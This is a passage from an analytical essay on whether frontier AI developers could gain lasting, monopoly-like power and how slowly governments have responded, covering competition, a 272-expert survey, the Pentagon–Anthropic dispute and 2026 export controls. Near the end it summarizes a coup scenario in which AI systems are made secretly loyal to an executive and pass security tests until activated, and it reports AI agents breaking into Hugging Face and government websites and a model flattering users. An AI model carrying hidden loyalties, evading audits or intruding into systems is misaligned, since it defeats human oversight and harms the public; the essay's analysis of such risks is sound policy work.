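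The sums have grown a great deal since scholars first made the argument. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost a little over $100 million to train. Anthropic has now committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Much of this capacity will presumably serve customers rather than train models, so not all of the spending is a cost of entry. But a newcomer competing at the frontier has to find data centers and chips that the leaders have not reserved.

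AI may also help its developers build better AI. A developer can use its best model in its own research before anyone else has access to it, so a small lead could grow. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If AI had already begun to speed up AI research, we would expect the faster progress that METR found, although a few good ideas from human researchers could look the same to outsiders.

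Governments may come to depend on the developers too, as Britain depended on the East India Company and the United States now depends on SpaceX. The evidence for this is mixed. The Pentagon has been able to carry on a long legal fight with Anthropic, presumably because other companies also sell it capable models. The Pentagon would find it much harder to be in dispute with all of them at once.

Evidence on lobbying is also mixed. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft AI law in Congress, and then that it would rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates objected. That month Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the share sale could bring risk into the financial system. The sale went ahead in November. A company that can put a draft law in front of legislators has influence, but Ohio sued Standard Oil even though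 the company had influential friends in state politics.

### Why competition might continue

Goldstein and Salib reply that high training costs do not keep competitors out for long. Natural monopoly depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to the market. By their rough figures, a developer might spend $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, and take in more than $10 billion. Several companies can afford the fixed cost in a market like that.

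Their main argument is about *fast followers*, companies that match the best model some months after its release. Doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a company willing to be slightly behind can spend far less. Better methods also halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model much better than GPT-4 that had cost just over $5 million to train. Critics pointed out that this figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib accept that, but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out its research too.

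They compare the industry with a railroad whose track halves in price every eight months. The first company to lay a line would soon face a competitor that had paid a fraction as much.

On this account, user data matter less than they used to because developers now improve models largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Engineers have to build good practice problems, and even a billion casual conversations don't help much with that. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began flattering people. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for two models that are good at different things.

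Prices since then support the argument. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent, a much steeper fall than average. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. This pressure is real but small, since the company's total revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

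Customers are also using the cheaper alternatives. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies large and small were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Record's account names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among them. Once a company has downloaded a model, the developer can't raise its price or switch it off. For security reasons, the chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work, which would remove some of the competition that now limits American developers.

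*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* went further in August 2026. It called the leading models basically commodities, which lose their value within months and compete with free models only slightly behind them, and doubted that the developers would ever be sustainably profitable. Investors evidently disagreed by November. The essay also gives a good reason not to equate weak profits with weak power. It argues that the government should take over the two companies if they fail, because the public would find them "too valuable to let die". British ministers felt much the same about the East India Company, which kept its army even though it was repeatedly short of money.

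Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI is not a monopoly today and probably won't become one. Even if it did, they think the best response to its market power might be to do nothing for now, because the prospect of temporary high profits encourages companies to innovate. They do want governments to regulate AI for other reasons, including the risk that it will help people build weapons.

The case against a lasting monopoly is strong for ordinary customers. A bookkeeping firm loses little by using last spring's best model. The case is weaker where being first matters most, as it may for a government trying to find the flaws in its software before an enemy does. A lag of a few months also matters more when models improve faster. On the Remote Labor Index, a developer that was 13 months behind the leader in November 2026 would have scored 2.5 percent when the leader scored 41.3 percent.

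They also studied the market for models separately from the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they accept look more concentrated. This makes the argument clearer but leaves out companies such as Google, which builds models, designs chips and rents computing power to its competitors.

### One dominant developer or a dominant group

Standard Oil and Bell each dominated a market alone, so a refiner or caller who wanted to avoid them had almost no alternative. In *collective dominance*, a few companies together control something that others need, although a customer could do without any one of them.

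No single AI developer is dominant. OpenAI's revenue was about two and a half times Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2025 and less than two thirds of Anthropic's a year later. Goldstein and Salib list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as companies that could each plausibly have claimed to have the world's best model at some point in the past two or three years. If any of them had closed, its customers would have lost some time and money and switched to another.

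But the lead keeps passing among the same few developers. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe the frontier as "somewhat concentrated", with roughly four firms. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which in 2017 seemed the obvious future monopolist. That shows newcomers could once reach the frontier, though Anthropic was founded in 2021, before developers were signing contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power.

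The evidence therefore fits a market in which a small group of developers jointly dominates the frontier, while competition is strong among models a few months behind. How much the group's dominance matters depends on how much people need the newest models, and that need could rise or fall quickly.

Goldstein and Salib offer a scenario to show that AI companies can still be powerful when they compete on price. World output grows by 10 percent a year and reaches $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy and take in $10 trillion each. Because they compete fiercely, each keeps only 1 percent as profit, or $100 billion, about what the most successful technology companies earn now. There would be little basis for an antitrust objection. The four companies would still be doing work that used to employ a large part of humanity, and Goldstein and Salib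 describe them as "immensely powerful".

Rivalry limits what such a group can do. Four competing developers can't easily threaten a government together, as the East India Company's directors could on their own, and each has a reason to help the government against the others. But they may want the same things from a legislature. The railroads of 1872 were also rivals, yet three of them joined the South Improvement plan.

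American antitrust enforcers have more experience with single companies than with groups, since nearly all the monopolization suits that Kovacic counted targeted one company. The Federal Trade Commission's case against eight oil companies never reached trial. Breaking up one of four leading AI developers would do much less than breaking up Bell did, since the other three would remain.

### What 272 experts expected

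In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

One of the risks was *power centralization*, in which AI concentrates power and resources in the groups that own or have access to powerful systems. Experts rated its expected severity at 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost as high as the three highest-rated risks.

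| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | The same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Of all the experts, 23.5 percent named power centralization among the three risks that worried them most. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 percent.

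The 18 percent figure is hard to interpret because the survey defined its terms broadly. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilization such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is low for a risk that involves companies worth over a trillion dollars. The definition of power centralization included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and the powerful group could be a government. Some experts may therefore have been thinking of unemployment or dictatorship rather than a company that no state can restrain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such averages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts.

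Competitive dynamics is the risk that developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. The experts thought sensible precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from such racing by more than half, but from power centralization by only about two fifths. One participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The experts saw no contradiction in worrying about both risks at once. The two can occur together when a few dominant developers compete hard against one another.

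They gave these answers when Anthropic was earning about $1.4 billion a quarter and the best AI agent could complete one in 40 freelance projects.

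## How fast governments have responded to AI developers

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of the Act's main duties will not apply until August 2028. The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter one Friday afternoon in June 2026, and the company withdrew its two most advanced models from all its customers the same day. The slow measures are laws that may last for decades, while the fast ones were mostly orders and requests, several of which the government dropped within weeks.

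### When to start the clock

OpenAI was not yet evidently dominant when it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the obvious starting date for measuring how fast governments responded. ChatGPT was popular, but no official had yet described a market that OpenAI controlled, and nobody needed the product the way households in 1879 needed kerosene.

Official warnings about concentrated power came later. In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published an update paper on the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. The authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few technology companies to the market, and warned that these could weaken competition. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission described the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. Both the authority and the FTC staff were more worried about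 companies such as Microsoft and Google than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

A third possible date is March 2026, when the Pentagon declared its use of Anthropic's models a security risk, partly because the company could limit what the models did. The declaration put a developer's influence over a state function on the official record.

| Clock starts | Time to the first EU duties on developers of general-purpose models (August 2025) | Time to December 2026 |
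|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 32 months | 48 months |
| British warning, April 2024 | 16 months | 32 months |
| Pentagon's declaration, March 2026 | The duties came first | 9 months |

April 2024 comes closest to the definition of evident dominance, although the British paper described dominance more as a risk than as an established fact. Someone who agrees with Goldstein and Salib that AI is not a monopoly could argue that the response period has not yet begun and that governments are early.

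Counting from April 2024, governments took 16 months to impose the first binding duties on AI developers, compared with an average of about 15 years for the four historical monopolies. But a quick first rule may change little, as happened with Bell.

### Laws that took years

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 39 months after the European Commission proposed it. The Commission had written it with uses like facial recognition in mind, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Act's *high-risk* duties cover AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

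| Law | Proposed or introduced | First duties on frontier developers | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2025 at the earliest | January 2027 | At most 24 months |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties will have taken 79 and 87 months to come into force. California's figure of 12 months excludes an earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024 gives 23 months.

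The state laws mostly require disclosure. California and New York make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). Illinois will also make them hire independent auditors, starting in 2028. A developer can obey all three laws and still charge any price, refuse any customer and reserve as much computing power as it can pay for. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes last quarter.

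The EU Act limits developers more directly than any of the three state laws. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm as well as report on it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue and order a model off the market. But it can use these powers only to enforce the Act, which does not prohibit a developer from becoming too powerful.

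The European Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026). The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model is released in Europe, so it was unclear whether the Act applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

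Disclosure laws can still speed up a later response, because officials will learn sooner what developers are doing. But these laws would mainly reduce the recognition lag, which was the smaller part of the delay in three of the four historical cases.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude, its family of models, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeals court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term, and the company refused on February 26. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March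 3. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The removal order came ten days after the ultimatum. The court cases have taken nine months so far. There are two because the Pentagon relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and struck down one designation in August. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labeling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May the administration was similarly defending the blacklisting in court while working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model.

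The other designation was made under a 2018 procurement law, which requires any challenge to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In April, that court refused to suspend the designation but agreed that the case needed a quick decision (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). It ruled two to one for the government on September 25.

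The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. This left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

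On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

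The Pentagon was opposing limits that a company had set on government use of its product, so a government win removes a restraint on the government. This dispute is therefore not a case of a state limiting private power in the usual sense.

The majority's worry is still partly about private power. A company that can decide which military operations its software will support has influence over something states normally control alone. Members of Parliament had a similar complaint about the East India Company's wars. But the Pentagon solved the problem only for itself, by no longer buying from Anthropic. Anthropic could still work with other agencies while the cases continued, and defense contractors could use Claude in work that wasn't for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explained in April. Anthropic earned more in the quarter when it lost the appeal than in any previous quarter.

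Some of the work went to Anthropic's largest rival, OpenAI. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Punishing one developer this way shifts power among the leading developers without reducing their combined power.

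### Early access and the withdrawal of two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump was due to sign an executive order in response on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a weaker version on June 2 (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)).

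The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order disclaims any licensing requirement. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

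Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, ten days after the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) states that the letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* notes that the company had released Fable widely only that week.

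The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. A company in that position would probably say this even if it were false. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

On June 26 the US Commerce Department let some American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes these terms from the commerce secretary's letter.

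OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing in advance to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. It objected to making this a regular practice (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked "the government picking the customers". The administration cleared a general release on July 8.

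| Government action in 2026 | Speed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's removal order | 10 days after the ultimatum | In force in November, rehearing request pending |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Same day | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Before the launch | Lifted after 12 days |
| Early-access framework | About 2 months after the executive order | Finished in August, unpublished |

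### Coercion and lasting limits

These episodes show that the US government can still stop a leading developer in a day, which a state that had already lost control of the company could not do. But a state can have this ability for years without placing a lasting limit on the company's power.

A lasting limit binds the next president as well as the current one, and applies to every company in the same position. Those companies can read it and challenge it in court, and the public can see whether officials enforce it. The June 12 order was secret, applied to one company and lasted 18 days. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on the order before Commerce withdrew it.

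The order's probable legal basis helps explain its odd form. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 law that lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs an export license for activities that may help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used it to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never this broadly. An export law covers access by foreigners, so Commerce had to aim the order at foreigners even if it worried that anyone could misuse the model.

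The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result licensing under another name. So does the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, whose *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a pre-approval system that is voluntary only on paper. A normal licensing system publishes its standards, but four months after the executive order, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered.

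Secrecy makes it easier to misuse the power to approve or hold back models. The Center for American Progress imagines a president approving one developer's model while holding back a competitor's, perhaps because his family has invested in the first. Even if this never happens, developers have a reason to stay on good terms with the president. A developer that does so could end up more powerful than it would have been with no controls.

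On a more hopeful reading, a later Congress would have something to build on. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need a government test of when a model has become dangerous, and the executive order creates one. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law.

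### A morally binding promise

On September 29, 2026, about 20 executives and investors had lunch at the White House and signed a commitment they called "morally binding". They included Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, and Trump signed it too. Under the commitment, as described in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), companies should control their models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Zuckerberg said this committee would be each company's own board.

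No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" but did not say what they would be. OpenAI had just confirmed outside researchers' discovery that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier.

The closest historical parallel to the White House commitment is the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, which was stronger because AT&T made specific promises while a federal suit was pending. The White House commitment does not count as a response even by the lowest standard, which requires a binding rule.

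OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a standards body of their own, which they hope to launch by early 2027. One of its jobs would be to decide how developers report incidents.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals for frontier developers by the end of November. According to Parekh, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill on safety testing in April, on the day Anthropic warned about Mythos. Five months later it had stalled along with dozens of others. The chairman of the responsible House committee did not expect a vote until 2027.

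Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, lists the proposals that lawmakers were promoting in November:

- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. Lieu had found little support for such a bill in the summer.
- Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. Developers would be liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, and states could pass stricter laws.
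- Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires.
- Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

These bills would do much more than require disclosure. The Beyer-Jacobs proposal comes closest to a lasting limit, because it would give a public authority a regular say over what developers release. The Casar-Sanders ban might do more to slow the growth of developers' power, but it would be harder to enforce, since AI already does much of the leading developers' research. None of the four bills is mainly about market power, so addressing that is left to antitrust laws and suits like the one against Google.

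The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Another bipartisan draft, which Pillsbury (2026) described in June, would create a federal framework but temporarily override some state AI laws. If Congress passed only the override, developers would face fewer binding duties than they do now.

### Whether existing powers are enough

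The New York Times report that Parekh summarizes, based on more than 20 interviews, concludes that the gap between AI and the policy for it is one of the widest ever for a technology. A British member of Parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years, not weeks or months. Their resources are also small. Kornbluh says the U.S. government's AI testing center has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

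Trump takes the opposite view. At the September lunch he praised the companies' "self-policing" and said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. His June order directs the attorney general to prioritize existing laws against hacking and fraud. The best evidence for this view is that Anthropic and OpenAI quickly did what the government wanted in June without a new statute.

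But criminal law works poorly when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and prosecutors might not be able to show that anyone intended the break-in. Export controls worked on Fable because Anthropic ran the model on computers it could switch off. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate such models.

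Ramzanali and Lenhart object more broadly that a law about a few frontier developers would leave older problems in place. They argue that the United States has built up *regulatory debt* by relying on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones that suit new technology. The term is based on *technical debt*, which programmers build up when they take shortcuts to finish software on time, making every later change harder. The United States never properly regulated search engines, app stores, cloud computing or the trade in personal data, and AI developers now depend on all of them.

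Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the argument to a popular proposal for an industry-run AI regulator like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested it, and Altman and Musk praised it. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI version would have no such laws to enforce and no such supervisor, so they want Congress to create an expert agency for AI and the markets around it.

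The idea of regulatory debt explains the events of 2026 well. Officials used an export law to recall a product and a sabotage law to settle a contract dispute, and both caused confusion that a purpose-built law might have avoided. But old laws are not always a debt. Ohio beat the Standard Oil trust with ordinary corporation law, and the government used the 84-year-old Sherman Act to file the suit that broke up Bell. Those laws set general rules for what companies could do, which courts could apply to any company. The June order rested on one official's judgment about one company, so it gives the next official very little to build on.

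## Whether a long lag is tolerable with AI

American society survived 32 years of delay over Standard Oil and 70 over the Bell System. The argument that it can't afford the same patience with AI developers has four premises:

1. Effective responses to private power have often taken decades.
2. AI developers could gain comparable power within years.
3. Their power could become irreversible before any state responds.
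4. Institutions will not speed up enough unaided.

If all four premises are true, a lag as long as the historical ones is not tolerable with AI. But the last three don't have to be probable. Their joint probability is *q*, the chance that a state which waits will be too late to act against a harmful company. In the earlier worked example with a permanent loss of 1,000, acting early became the better choice once *q* passed 4 to 11 percent, depending on how well early action works. If each of the three premises is only 40 percent likely, given the ones before, *q* is 6.4 percent. So a critic has to show that the story is very unlikely, not just that it probably won't happen.

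### What the slow cases establish

The first premise relies on monopolies that are famous partly because nobody stopped them early. Northern Securities, by contrast, lost within 28 months. But the argument depends only on capable states sometimes taking decades to respond, and the four cases are enough to show that.

A better objection is that politicians took decades because the problems weren't urgent. Kerosene was cheap and most households eventually got a telephone, so a government might act faster in a real emergency. But the East India Company went on governing Bengal for more than 80 years after the famine there, whose victims had no vote in Britain. Voters would presumably act faster to protect themselves, so the premise that states respond slowly is most secure for harm that falls on outsiders or that voters notice late.

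### Lags counted in doublings

A government's delay in responding to AI is better measured by how much AI grows in the meantime than by years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, if a law took three years to pass, the computing power sold each quarter would double four times before it passed, a 16-fold increase.

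| Process | Length | Doublings | Growth if the pace held |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, introduction to first duties | 12 months | 1.3 | 2.5-fold |
| Northern Securities, announcement to final judgment | 28 months | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| A three-year legislative process | 36 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| EU AI Act, proposal to first duties on developers | 51 months | 5.7 | 51-fold |
| An average dissolution suit | 8 years | 10.7 | About 1,600-fold |

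Standard Oil's 32-year lag would equal almost 43 doublings, or growth by a factor of about seven trillion. No supply of silicon or electricity could support that much growth, so the pace must slow long before then, and doublings are a useful unit only for lags of a few years.

Other measures give faster growth. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) counts all the chips available rather than each quarter's sales and finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 36-fold in three years. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that spending on computing power has been quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

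Computing power is only a rough proxy for power over other people. It can understate what developers gain, because newer chips do more useful work per calculation. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Growth in chips can also overstate a developer's gain in power. If every developer has 16 times as many chips, none of them has gained on the others, and the government may have more chips too. A 16-fold increase is four doublings, but a company with 30 percent of a market can double its share only once. And 16 times as many chips don't give a company 16 times as much influence in Congress.

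The best objection to the second premise is therefore that all this growth is in inputs. No AI developer taxes anyone or has an army, and customers who dislike one developer can switch to another. But private power has grown quickly even without exponential technology. Standard Oil's share of American refining rose from about 4 percent to at least 90 percent in nine years. To do something similar, an AI developer would have to keep its competitors from catching up, which none has managed so far.

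### A lead that widens itself

A developer's lead could widen if its unreleased models sped up its research, because each model would help build the next one sooner.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) illustrates this with a calculation. Better methods make developers about three times as efficient in their use of computing power each year. If AI researchers raised that yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, a developer would make a year of ordinary progress in six months, because two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain. The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but the rate has only doubled. Tripling it would require a 27-fold yearly gain, which would deliver a year of ordinary progress in four months.

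*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a more extreme case, citing Davidson's estimate that once AI can do all of AI research, there is a 40 percent chance that better software alone will produce three years' worth of progress in the next four months. If that happened, a competitor four months behind the leader would trail it by about as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. The leader could use its lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training runs.

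Davidson and colleagues also list reasons why competitors might catch up. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. Followers can copy a result a year or two later with much less computing power, and spies may steal models. They consider these reasons weaker than the ones for concentration, but their estimate of how fast software could improve is one researcher's forecast about a situation nobody has observed.

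Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. According to Kornbluh, the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. More research labor helps only if there are enough chips to run the experiments. Research at twice the speed has not hit that limit, but he thinks the limit may matter later and calls an explosion of progress "far from inevitable".

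Others doubt that AI caused the speed-up at all. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a discussion thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were not good enough then to have caused that. Anthropic's pace doubled more than a year later, so it may have gotten the same one-time gain late.

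A similar dispute concerns the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dated its start to February 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

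These doubts matter for irreversibility because competitors can copy a one-time gain, as Anthropic seems to have done with OpenAI's, while a feedback loop would favor whoever entered it first. The evidence so far fits either explanation.

### A workforce loyal to a few people

Until now, anyone who wanted to rule has needed other people's cooperation. The East India Company lost India after its own soldiers rebelled, and the Hudson's Bay Company couldn't punish Sayer because it had no soldiers to face the crowd. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power.

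In the paper's main scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow the executive's instructions. The executive then tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. No human engineer is left to notice, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. The company eventually sells such systems to the army, where they pass the security tests and behave normally until the executive wants them to act. A coup doesn't need the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when nobody stopped them.

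Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10²³ calculations per second available by 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If models become as efficient as brains, the company could run a workforce of between a million and ten billion of them. For comparison, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion for the number of AI agents that could soon exist worldwide, assuming they run on cheap models.

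Power of this kind could be permanent, because strikes and mutinies can't remove a ruler whose workers and soldiers are machines. Such a ruler doesn't even have to keep the original supporters happy.

But this route depends on someone giving AI systems control of enough weapons, and generals have their own reasons not to buy AI forces that might obey someone else. Davidson and colleagues accept that militaries will be cautious, and in 2025 they wrote that the deception researchers could then train into models was basic and easy to discover. But they worry that a war scare would rush militaries into buying, and that auditors would have to search for hidden loyalties using weaker AI than the company that inserted them had. The second problem arises only if one company is far ahead.

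### Growth that outsiders cannot see

The response lag starts when dominance becomes evident. If a developer's power grew entirely inside the company, its dominance might never become evident, and a government could lose control without the lag ever starting.

Stix and colleagues use the term *internal deployment* for making an AI system available only within the company that built it. They argue that developers may increasingly keep their best models to themselves, because selling access helps competitors and a model that can do the work of thousands of researchers may be worth more in the company's own laboratory than on the market. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. At the doubled pace in their calculation, a six-month delay would hide a year of ordinary progress.

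In the past, outsiders could estimate a developer's progress from the data centers it built, but they would miss progress that came from better software running on the same chips. Stix and colleagues warn that such progress "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". By contrast, even when Standard Oil made purchases in secret, buyers and railroads could see that independent refiners were disappearing.

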